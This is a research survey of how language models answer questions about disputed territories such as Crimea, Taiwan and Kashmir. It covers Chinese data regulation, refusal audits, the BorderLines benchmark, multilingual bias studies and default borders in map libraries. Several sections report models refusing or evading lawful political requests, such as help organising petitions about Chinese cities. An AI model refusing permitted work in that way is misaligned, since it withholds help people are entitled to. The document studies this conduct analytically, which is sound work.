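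The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research that the public cannot use. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and what rules its labellers followed.

A draft from April 2023 would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any service to the public. The final text requires this only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). That category has turned out to be broad. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

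A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 attaches numbers to these duties. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out requirements for every stage of a model's development:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Check a random sample and reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" information |
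| Preparing the corpus | Filter all training data by keywords, classification models, manual checks or similar methods |
| Post-training | Use test questions that provoke risky answers to improve the model, then test it again |
| Answers | Keep at least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Refusals | Refuse plainly extreme questions and attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer everything else |

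These requirements make it harder to separate the effect of training text from the effect of imposed rules. If a provider counts articles that treat Taiwan as a country as illegal, a Taiwanese newspaper could fail the 5% test and be excluded from the corpus. The model would then repeat the official position partly because its training text contained little else. The standard also calls for providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which on Taiwan's status probably means the official view. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

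The regulator has acted on both the data that developers collect and the answers their models give. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the regulator's report on a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. According to the report, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

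A company can block questions or answers with a filter in its own service, outside the model. The filter no longer applies when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere. Behavior learned in training remains in the model, so a company in another country that builds a product on it may unknowingly include that behavior.

### Refusals in Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

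The researchers then tried to separate the effect of training text from that of regulation. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese text played a part. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so technical weakness or general caution among Chinese developers cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four. Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins may be the reason.

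The language comparison does not fully separate the effect of rules from that of training text. Chinese companies choose and filter their English data too, so censored training data could cause refusals in both languages. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the gap. Their overall rates also combine questions about Taiwan with others about dissidents and protests, and a refusal to discuss Taiwan is not a statement about who it belongs to.

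A more tightly controlled test comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. The same request could therefore concern China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. These are the shares that each group of models refused in English:

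| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Since Kimi answered the Canadian request, neither a lack of information about organising petitions nor a general tendency to refuse political requests can explain the refusal.

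Repeating the experiment in Chinese reduced the gap between China and foreign countries by about 42 percentage points, partly because the models evaded requests without openly refusing them in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. A difference remained even when the researchers counted evasions as failures to help. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, the gap should have been wider in Chinese, so the result favours rules or post-training as the explanation. Liu and colleagues more cautiously say that their design cannot identify the cause. Their requests concerned political activity, not territory.

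A country's laws cannot be the whole explanation. No Chinese rule obliged the American developers to treat China differently, yet their models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found something similar in ten commercial models, according to ABC News. The board asked in English on behalf of a user in Australia. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising the king of Thailand or China's leader. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that absorbed bias and companies' concern about legal risk might both have contributed.

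*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) covers Taiwan more directly. In March 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate leaders and countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it still rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Of the countries and regions in the survey, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, so the researchers found no general rule that models favour their home country.

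DeepSeek's ratings seem to reflect a corpus with much Western text, partly offset by later training in the opposite direction. A high rating for Taiwan does not show what the model would say about Taiwan's sovereignty, since a person can admire Taiwan and still regard it as part of China.

The researchers also read the intermediate text that DeepSeek writes before it answers. When they asked about Xi, the model routinely mentioned in this text that it should avoid sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, which did not come up in its final answers. Chang and colleagues treat such passages as direct evidence of built-in restrictions. The passages do show that the model connected Taiwan with caution when nobody had asked about it. But a model can learn this from examples in post-training, or even from its corpus, without an explicit instruction to avoid Taiwan.

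### How far later training moves an answer

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models: Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, and three versions of it that other developers had trained further. Saiga was made for Russian speakers and Lapa for Ukrainian speakers. MamayLM, from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, was also made for Ukraine. Because the models share a base, differences between them should come from the later training.

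The researchers gave each model ten pairs of opposing positions on subjects including Crimea, the 2014 revolution in Kyiv and the killings at Bucha. The model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised position and the Russian one. In one version, they told it to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments before dividing the 100%. The other version was conversational. They ran both in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

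With the structured task in Russian, the models gave these scores to the internationally recognised position:

| Model | Later training for | Average of ten subjects | Crimea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | none | 70% | 75% |
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% | 75% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian speakers | 77.5% | 75% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian speakers | 50.5% | 75% |

Later training moved the averages a long way, in an unexpected direction. Lapa gave the Russian positions almost half the total, while Saiga's answers rejected them more firmly than Gemma's did. The gap was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", where Saiga gave the internationally recognised position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Their answers listed much the same facts, but Saiga's described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as a legitimate school of history.

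Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's later training consisted mostly of literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's included Russian texts that argue against these claims. They did not examine the data, so this is a guess. But the results show that a model's slant is poor evidence of its developer's intentions, since someone who saw only Lapa's answers might conclude that its makers supported Russia.

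On Crimea, all four models gave exactly 75%. The researchers think the corpus contains so much legal documentation on the peninsula's status that later training could not change the answer, but there are other explanations. Scores of around 75% were common throughout the experiment, so the figure may be a stock reply for "probably". Two of the models also produced word-for-word identical texts on Crimea, which suggests that their later training barely covered the subject, rather than that it covered the subject but failed to change the answer. All four models agreed exactly in only this one condition, and their scores on Crimea differed in the other languages and in the conversational version.

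The form of the question can matter as much as the training. When Gemma had to rank arguments in Russian about whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, but gave that position only 35%. It gave the same position 75% in the conversational version. An audit that used only one form could mistake the effect of that form for a fixed opinion.

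### An experiment with and without the claim

To find out what a territorial claim does to a model, researchers would have to train it twice, once with the claim in the corpus and once without. Both runs should use the same design, document order and random starting values. It would be better to edit only the label, changing "Simferopol, Russia" to "Simferopol", than to delete whole documents, which would also remove their other content. A third run could use "Simferopol, Ukraine". The researchers would need to repeat each run with new starting values, because training is partly random and a single pair of models could differ by chance.

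They should test the models before any post-training, and then put each one through two kinds: one with no guidance on Crimea and one with examples that call its status disputed. The test could be a form that asks for the country of a hotel in Simferopol. Suppose the models filled in "Russia" this often (the numbers are invented):

| Corpus | No guidance on Crimea | Trained to call Crimea disputed |
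|---|---|---|
| With the claim | 30% | 25% |
| Without the claim | 5% | 4% |

Without guidance, the claim in the corpus adds 25 percentage points. The guidance removes only 5 points when the claim is present, so in this example the text has a much larger effect than the guidance. A direct question about who owns Crimea might give the opposite result, since the guidance covers that question. Researchers could also vary the number of edited addresses to find out how many it takes to change an answer. In separate runs, they could replace the addresses with explicit arguments to see whether those have the same effect.

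Waight and colleagues describe changing a large model's training data as the ideal test, but they did not run it because companies keep their procedures secret and training many models from scratch costs too much. A small model would avoid both problems. OLMo 3's developers publish the data for its pretraining and much of its post-training, and researchers could find the passages to edit in the same way that C4 was searched for wording about Crimea. The effect might differ in size in commercial models, though, since the larger model from each company showed the wider gap in the Chinese and English comparisons.

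## What models answer when asked who owns a territory

The 2022 test of ChatGPT consisted of nine questions about three territories. Later researchers have asked models about hundreds of territories in dozens of languages and scored the answers. The scores depend on which answers the researchers count as right and whether they let a model decline to name an owner.

### The BorderLines test

Li and colleagues built the BorderLines dataset from the May 2023 version of English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. They kept current disputes over land between at least two countries, which left 251 territories. Some are uninhabited, while Taiwan has almost 24 million people. The dataset names a single country as the "controller" of 161 territories and lists the controller of the other 90 as unknown.

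The researchers asked a multiple-choice question about each territory, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", in English and in the main language of each claimant. This made 726 questions in 49 languages. They used Google Translate to translate the sentence pattern once for each language and the place names separately. This keeps the wording the same across territories and makes the translation less likely to favour a claimant. It can also produce grammatical errors, and for some smaller languages the software left names in English.

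The scoring starts from a concurrence score, CS. It is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Li and colleagues build five measures from it:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | CS(listed controller, answer in English) |
| Controller's language | CS(listed controller, answer in the controller's language) |
| Other claimants' languages | average of CS(listed controller, answer) over those languages |
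| Bias ratio | (controller's language − other languages) ÷ other languages |
| Consistency | sum of CS over all ordered pairs of answers ÷ n(n − 1), for n answers |

Morocco claims Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. In the researchers' example, a model asked who owns Ceuta answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Spain controls the city, so factual recall is 100. The score is also 100 in Spanish, the controller's language, and 0 in Arabic.

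The bias ratio is then (100 − 0) ÷ 0, which is undefined. The consistency score covers the six ordered pairs that the three answers form. Only the Spanish and English answers agree, which makes two matching pairs, so the score is 200 ÷ 6, or 33.3.

A score of zero for a single territory doesn't break the calculation in practice, because the researchers average each score over all the territories before dividing. GPT-4, for instance, averaged 76.9 in controllers' languages and 63.2 in the others. Dividing the 13.7-point gap by 63.2 gives a bias ratio of about 22%.

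### What the older models answered

The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, apart from two that the researchers added later, and developers have since replaced most of them. Their scores are mainly useful as history and as a check on the measures. This selection covers five of them:

| Model | Factual recall | Controller's language | Other claimants' languages | Bias ratio (%) | Consistency |
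|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0 | 43.5 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 58.4 | 71.6 | 36.9 | 94.2 | 53.9 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 50.3 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 59.3 |
| mT5 13B | 52.5 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 2.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 60.5 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 17.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 70.8 |

BLOOM, an open multilingual model, tended to choose the country whose language the question was in. It named the controller 71.6% of the time when asked in the controller's own language, but did worse than chance in the languages of rival claimants. Further training on instructions, which produced BLOOMZ, more than halved the bias ratio but also lowered factual recall.

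A model can have a low bias ratio and still answer poorly. Random guessing scores zero, and mT5 scores close to zero with answers only slightly better than guesses. GPT-4 has a higher ratio than GPT-3 even though it agreed with the listed controller more often in every kind of language. The researchers also measured these two models differently. They read GPT-4's choice from its written reply, but for the other models in the table, including GPT-3, they calculated which country's name was the most probable continuation.

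### Answering as a citizen or a peacekeeper

Li and colleagues then varied GPT-4's instructions to see how easily its answers would change. In one version, they told it to begin "As a citizen of" the country whose language the question was in, and in another, "As a UN peacekeeper". In a third, they gave it the main religion and language of each claimant and asked it to reason from them.

| Instruction | Factual recall | Bias ratio (%) | Consistency, all territories | Consistency, unknown controller |
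|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.5 | 21.6 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| Citizen | 80.1 | 33.8 | 63.7 | 52.8 |
| UN peacekeeper | 80.1 | 10.2 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Religion and language | 70.8 | 21.5 | 76.3 | 70.5 |

Telling GPT-4 to answer as a citizen raised the bias ratio by more than half, while telling it to answer as a peacekeeper halved the ratio. The peacekeeper prompt also included an instruction to "adhere to the internationally recognized status of the territory", which probably explains part of the drop. For territories with no country listed as the controller, GPT-4's answers were less consistent in the peacekeeper role than with no role assigned.

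Three individual disputes show how uneven the effect was. Each cell gives the answers in the two languages named on the left:

| Territory | Plain | Citizen | UN peacekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea (Russian / Ukrainian) | Russia / Ukraine | Russia / Ukraine | Ukraine / Ukraine |
| Taiwan (simplified / traditional Chinese) | Taiwan / Taiwan | China / Taiwan | China / Taiwan |
| Golan Heights (Hebrew / Arabic) | Israel / Israel | Israel / Syria | Israel / Syria |

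For Taiwan, the options were the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the People's Republic of China. The peacekeeper role removed the disagreement over Crimea but created disagreements over Taiwan and the Golan Heights, which Israel annexed from Syria in 1981. The Hebrew answer on the Golan also went against the role's instruction, because most governments regard the area as Syrian.

Reasoning from religion and language reversed the answers on Crimea, which became Ukraine when the question was in Russian and Russia when it was in Ukrainian. About half the residents of the Golan are Israelis and half are Arabs. GPT-4 cited Judaism and Hebrew when asked about the territory in Hebrew, and Islam and Arabic when asked in Arabic, although most of the Arab residents are Druze.

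Later models still respond strongly to a national role. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models opposing national accounts of historical events and asked which was correct. On events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 81% of the time. When the researchers told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. Asking it to be unbiased barely changed its preference for the American account, which it chose 83% of the time. The events were mostly wars, crises and sanctions, so the results are only weak evidence of how a role affects answers about territory.

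### What the BorderLines scores reward

Li and colleagues measure "factual recall" by agreement with a Wikipedia list, although the name suggests a test of knowledge. They define the controller as the country with official authority over a territory, but the list prints a country in bold when it has full control, which means de facto control and not legal right. The distinction matters little for Ceuta but a great deal for the Golan Heights.

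With Israel listed as the controller of the Golan, GPT-4's plain answers get full scores for recall in both languages and for consistency, with no measured bias. A model that answered "Syria" in both languages, as most governments would, would be just as consistent but score zero for recall. A model that answered "Ukraine" for Crimea, in line with the General Assembly, would also lose points if Wikipedia listed Russia as the controller.

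Editors also revise the list over time. Li and colleagues compared it with a version from August 2021 and found 181 territories in both. For 21 of them, about one in nine, only one version named a controller. Editors had made each of these changes deliberately, with sources and reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the editors' own opinions played a part.

Every prompt also told GPT-4 to pick one of the options and avoid "Unknown", although it could add a short explanation. When asked about Crimea in Russian, it chose Russia and added that other countries had not recognised the annexation and that many considered Crimea occupied Ukrainian territory. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia had annexed the peninsula in 2014 and that the international community considered this illegal.

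The two replies contain much the same facts, but the pair gets a consistency score of zero because the chosen letters differ. Part of the problem is that "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could mean either who governs the peninsula or who has the right to govern it.

### Crimea and Kashmir in newer models

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, including several territorial disputes. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer. Then they added arguments for the other side or for both sides, reversed the framing, and translated the question into the languages of the countries concerned.

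Eight of the nine models said that Ukraine owned Crimea. The exception was Mistral-7B, a small model that changed its answers on most issues. GPT-5 and five other commercial models answered "Ukraine" under every variation, including translation. On this evidence, the switch from "Ukraine" to "Russia" that GPT-4 made in 2023 is no longer typical.

Answers on Kashmir were much less settled than those on Crimea. When the researchers asked which side was justified, eight models answered India, but seven of them gave the opposite answer under at least one of the three wordings. The ninth, OpenAI's o3-mini, picked no side at first but did under all four variations. This contrast fits the UN's positions, which are firm on Crimea and open on Kashmir.

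Across seven issues that divide countries with different languages, the models switched sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish over islands in the Aegean. These reversals may overstate how firmly a model takes each side, because many prompts ended with the two countries in brackets, which invited the model to choose one. The researchers also kept the countries in a fixed order and used another language model to classify the replies. People who checked 60 of the classifications agreed with 58.

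### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

A model's answers can name the same owner in every language and still favor one side more in some languages than in others. Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, measured such differences in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. In September 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately), for a total of 67,200 scores.

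The statements form ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. A language's balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. If a model's agreement averaged 20 for the pro-Russian statements and 75 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, the balance would be −55.

| Language | Balance |
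|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin (simplified) | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

Answers in every language leaned towards Ukraine, including those in Russian. Those in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic, leaned least. A Russian speaker who asks these models will therefore usually get a more pro-Ukrainian answer than Russian state media would give, but a less pro-Ukrainian one than a Ukrainian speaker gets.

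Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared the result with three outside measures:

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support six UN resolutions on the war | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

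Where the language scores lean less towards Ukraine, the public tends to like Russia more, the government votes for Ukraine less often, and donors give it less aid. The correlation with UN votes is weak, at 0.384, so the scores and votes share about 15% of their variation, compared with 50% for the scores and aid. All three models showed the same pattern, and dropping any one pair of statements barely changed it.

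The correlations are less precise than the paper's intervals suggest. The interval for public opinion runs from 0.441 to 0.623, but it accounts only for random variation in the statements and replies and treats the 35 countries as fixed. Treating the countries as a sample gives an interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.76. Countries that share a language also share a score, whatever their governments do. These repeated scores did not create the correlations, because all three became slightly stronger when countries with identical sets of languages were merged.

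Chupilkin suggested that information warfare may have shaped the text in each language but did not examine any training data. Ordinary reporting could have the same effect.

Only two of the ten pairs concern Crimea. One is about whether Russia's historical ties or Ukraine's recognised borders should be the basis for a claim, and the other is about which side should accept the other's sovereignty in a fair peace. The rest cover topics such as NATO, sanctions and military aid. The paper doesn't report separate results for the Crimean pairs, so its balances measure sympathy in the war as a whole rather than views on who owns the peninsula.

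### Could weak command of a language explain the scores?

A model may give a middling rating to a statement it only half understands. If it does so for both sides of a pair, the balance moves towards zero, which in this study is a more pro-Russian score than the average. Suppose a model would have a balance of −54 in any language it handled well. If it could not interpret half the pairs in Sango and rated both sides of them 50, its balance there would be −27. That is almost exactly the actual score for Sango, so pro-Russian text is not needed to explain it.

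The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, at −38.25, and Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported its army. But if the score is the average of the country's two official languages, French and Sango, French must score about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. The country's position would then come entirely from Sango, which has very little text online.

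Models' weak command of some languages can't explain everything. They have far more text to learn from in Russian and Mandarin than in Swedish, yet both have scores closer to zero than Swedish does. Russian also has much more text than Ukrainian, and their scores differ by 25.5 points. After Ukraine, the most pro-Ukrainian countries are Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland, and the languages of the three Baltic countries are small. Weak command also affects the correlation with aid less, because most large donors are wealthy countries whose languages are well represented online.

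The most likely explanation is that political differences in the text account for much of the contrast among well-supported languages, while poor comprehension exaggerates the lean towards Russia in the least-supported ones. Researchers could help separate the two effects by adding pairs that nobody disputes, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Spain", and measuring how sharply the models distinguish them in each language. The study reports no such control, and its translations were checked only automatically. Li and colleagues considered asking about all 251 territories in languages with large, medium and small amounts of text, but dropped the idea because models might misunderstand the questions in languages with less text.

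### The developer's country and the form of the question

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) compared how the language of the question and the model's main training language influence the answer. The study tested small models built for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English speakers, along with GPT-4, on four East Asian disputes. Two were over islands: Dokdo, which South Korea holds and Japan claims as Takeshima, and the Senkakus, which Japan holds and China claims as Diaoyu.

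The Korean model, Bllossom, said Dokdo belonged to Korea in 12 of 16 replies and to Japan in one, across four languages and four forms of question. The Chinese model, Qwen1.5, did not favour its own country as consistently: on the Senkakus, it answered China seven times and Japan six. Even in Chinese, it answered China to an open question and to a choice between the two countries, but Japan to a true-or-false question and when asked to answer as a historian.

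Whether Bllossom gave an answer that could be scored also depended on the form of the question. Across all four disputes, 12 of its 16 replies to open questions took no side or were unusable, compared with 2 of its 48 replies to the more restricted forms. A forced choice may reveal a leaning that an open question hides, or it may create one. Kim and Kim could not tell which, because they had only one reply to each question and four disputes.

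A much larger audit is *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, by the Ukrainian newsroom Texty.org.ua and the startup OpenBabylon. They put 2,803 questions in English to 27 open-weight models. Each question had four answers, written to represent a pro-Ukrainian view, "Western neutrality", Russian propaganda, and ignorance or dismissal. These are the average shares of pro-Ukrainian answers by the developer's country:

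| Developer's country | Models | Pro-Ukrainian answers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 30.8% |
| France | 3 | 26.7% |
| United States | 13 | 25.4% |
| China | 8 | 22.1% |

The Chinese models also chose the Russian option most often, in 19.7% of cases. When asked whether Russia's incorporation of eastern Ukrainian territories reflected the residents' right to self-determination, one of them chose the answer that historical ties and referendums justified the incorporation.

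The share of pro-Ukrainian answers varied much more between individual models than between developers' countries, ranging from under 20% to around 40%. The instruction-following version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was among the most pro-Ukrainian models, while the reasoning version was among the least. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how any one model answers.

The wording of the options makes the percentages hard to interpret. Some pro-Ukrainian options used emotional phrases about heroism and "unwavering strength". Texty concedes that a model might choose a calmer option for its academic tone, even when that option was propaganda. The audit also counts "Western neutrality", the most common kind of answer, as a bias. Most of the questions were about subjects other than territory, such as history, religion and corruption.

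### Should every language get the same answer?

Li and colleagues consider it a fault when a model gives people different facts because they asked in different languages, and they warn that this can deepen divisions. They are surely right about questions of fact. A Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker who ask who governs Simferopol today should get the same answer. But a model can also be consistent by repeating one side's claim in every language.

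Tests on Taiwan provide an example. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions to 17 models in traditional Chinese and in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and contained none of a list of phrases such as "province of China". GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both. All three models score 100% for consistency. (Some of Qwen's failures were requests that its server blocked, so they show censorship and not a stated position.)

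The criteria for passing are partisan. Certain phrases mean automatic failure, so an answer that accurately reports Beijing's "One China principle" as Beijing's position would fail. Several American models lost points in Chinese after describing the dispute from China's perspective, which may have been only an attempt to present both sides.

Ko's headline figure of 15 biased models out of 17 also overstates the evidence for a language effect. In the published results, only 12 models gave better answers in one language than in the other, and five did equally well in both. DeepSeek Chat had the widest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers as propaganda for foreign readers. But the gap is only four questions, and by an exact statistical test, one at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

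A model can also be consistent by refusing to answer. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), when asked "Does Taiwan belong to China?", DeepSeek apologized and offered to talk about mathematics, while another model set out both governments' claims. A refusal avoids endorsing either side, but it withholds the uncontested fact that Taiwan has its own government. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the language. When Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) asked Russia's Alice chatbot which country had started the war, it replied in Russian that it had better stay silent, but answered "Russia" when prompted to reply in English.

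A better goal would be for models to state the same attributed facts in every language, much as Beverley and Limbaugh propose for databases. For Crimea, a model could say that Russia has governed the peninsula since 2014, that Ukraine claims it, and that the General Assembly regards it as Ukrainian. Some choices would remain, such as which claim comes first and whether to write Dokdo or Takeshima. BorderLines scores only the country the model picks, and Ko's test requires support for Taiwan's position, so neither gives credit for such an answer.

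Developers who train only for consistency may spread one language's slant to all the others. The easiest method would be to make every answer match the English one, since they test English most. In Chupilkin's study, the 112 languages would be equally consistent if they all agreed at −70 or all agreed at −27. Comparing languages is still a good way to find a problem, because when the facts are the same and the answers differ, something other than the facts has affected at least one answer.

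## What models assume when nobody asks about ownership

People who ask a model for a map, a sales dashboard, a list of addresses or a table of populations are seldom asking about sovereignty. The output still has to put every town in some country, and a model can do that without mentioning ownership. Audits can miss this. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, for instance, had models rate statements that openly claim Crimea for one side, but a model could favour Ukraine in every rating and still colour the peninsula as Russian on a map.

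### From "make a map of Europe" to a border

When someone asks a coding assistant to make a map of Europe, the assistant normally writes a short program. An outline of Europe takes thousands of coordinates, too many for the assistant to write out reliably from memory, so the program gets them from a package, a bundle of code and data that other programmers maintain.

Heiss (2025), in *How to move Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in maps with R*, takes one such program apart. In R, a language for statistics, these are the steps:

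1. The program calls `ne_countries()`, a function that returns the countries of the world.
2. The function supplies a file from Natural Earth, a free collection of map data.
3. In the low-resolution file, the entry for Russia contains 14 separate shapes. The second is the mainland and the fourteenth is Crimea.
4. A drawing command fills all 14 shapes with Russia's colour.

Heiss wrote this code by hand, but a model's program that calls the same function gets the same file, even if the word "Crimea" never appears in the program. The model's memory matters mainly at the first step, when it picks a package, probably one that was common in the code it was trained on.

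Natural Earth's data also has a field named SOVEREIGNT (the file format allows only ten letters). Dobrovolsky found that it lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign, while the next line contains UA-43, the peninsula's code in the international standard for regions, which places it in Ukraine. The field's name suggests a legal right, but under Natural Earth's own policy it records control, which neither a programmer nor a model could infer from the field alone.

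A developer could therefore retrain a model until it always said that Crimea was Ukrainian, and its maps would not change as long as its programs loaded the same file. Retraining could help if it taught the model to choose a different file or correct the border in code, but examples of good answers about international law would not teach that.

### One data update, many maps

The borders drawn by Plotly, a widely used charting library, depend on the map file it uses. In May 2022 dannycrief (2022) filed a bug report, *CRIMEA IS NOT RUSSIA*, because Plotly's maps put the peninsula in Russia. A maintainer replied that Plotly's Python package takes its maps from a JavaScript version, which depends on sane-topojson, a package that takes them from Natural Earth.

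Plotly's maps showed Crimea in Ukraine until 2019, when the developers updated the source data and the maps stopped showing it there. Someone noticed the change during the review, but the update went ahead. The maintainer wrote that Plotly had inherited the convention "somewhat accidentally" and did not intend its maps to express a political view. Plotly's documentation, *Choropleth Maps in R*, stated that Plotly included the data "as-is" and deferred to Natural Earth's policy on disputed borders.

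In January 2025 Plotly announced that it would switch to United Nations data, explaining that Natural Earth's policy can show occupied territory as part of the occupying state. According to the release notes for version 3.1.0 of Plotly's JavaScript library, countries and coastlines now come from the UN, while lakes, rivers and country subdivisions still come from Natural Earth.

A model can write the same few lines of Plotly code before and after the switch, and the map will show Crimea in a different country even though the model hasn't changed. Projects that stay on an older version of Plotly don't get the correction, and neither does code in which a model specifies an old version number copied from its training text.

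Apache Superset, a tool for business reports, had the same problem. In *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset*, zverok reports that version 4, released in April 2024, showed Crimea as part of Russia. The maintainers had not intended this and corrected it in the next release.

### Why Natural Earth draws control

Natural Earth's *Disputed boundaries policy* states that the project has drawn de facto boundaries since its launch in 2009, because laws vary from country to country and international law binds states only loosely. Natural Earth concedes that the policy "does not please everyone" but calls it "rigorous and self consistent". To count as a state, a territory needs a government that has declared independence and keeps administrative power over it, for example by collecting taxes and making laws. By this test Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia, is a sovereign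 state, while Kurdistan is part of Iraq because it has not declared independence. The same policy separates Taiwan from China and puts Palestine inside Israel, so it does not consistently favour one political camp.

Since version 5, released in December 2021, Natural Earth has also offered ready-made files for 31 national viewpoints, including Ukraine's and Russia's, but it kept de facto borders as the default. The stated aim is to let schoolteachers use the maps without worrying about breaking the law. In a post on OpenStreetMap, a user who appears to be Natural Earth's manager, Nathaniel Kelso, pointed out that India and China legally require maps to show their own version of the border, even around land they don't control.

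Plotly's maintainer made the more practical argument that when a map colours countries by a statistic, such as average income or life expectancy, the borders should match the area the figures cover. If Russian agencies count Crimea's residents, a map of Russian statistics should include Crimea. But this argument supports matching the border to each dataset, whereas a default draws the same border for all of them. If a Ukrainian population total includes Crimea but the map's area for Ukraine excludes it, the calculated population density will be too high.

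A user on the forum of Metabase, another reporting tool, argued in a post titled *World map must display Crimea as Ukraine* that Crimea is temporarily occupied, not disputed, and is internationally considered part of Ukraine. The user added that even if Crimea were disputed, a map should mark it as disputed and not as part of Russia. Natural Earth publishes a separate file of about 100 disputed and breakaway areas, but a program that loads only the country file won't show them.

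zverok makes three further points:

- Treating Crimea as an ordinary Russian region is useful to very few people outside Russia. Travel and trade there are subject to special legal restrictions, and demographers can't treat it as a normal region either.
- The file that puts Crimea in Ukraine carries the label of Ukraine's point of view, although those are the internationally recognised borders.
- Hardly anyone who is trying out a mapping library will look for an alternative file, and many libraries don't mention that one exists.

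The third point is the strongest, and people who do not side with zverok on the policy have confirmed it. Plotly's maintainer, who defended de facto borders, admitted that very few users supply their own boundaries because the right file is hard to find and convert. Heiss, who takes no side on the policy in the article, found that the viewpoint files exist only at the highest resolution and that the R function cannot load them. Heiss also could not tell from the documentation how to use the viewpoint columns in the other files.

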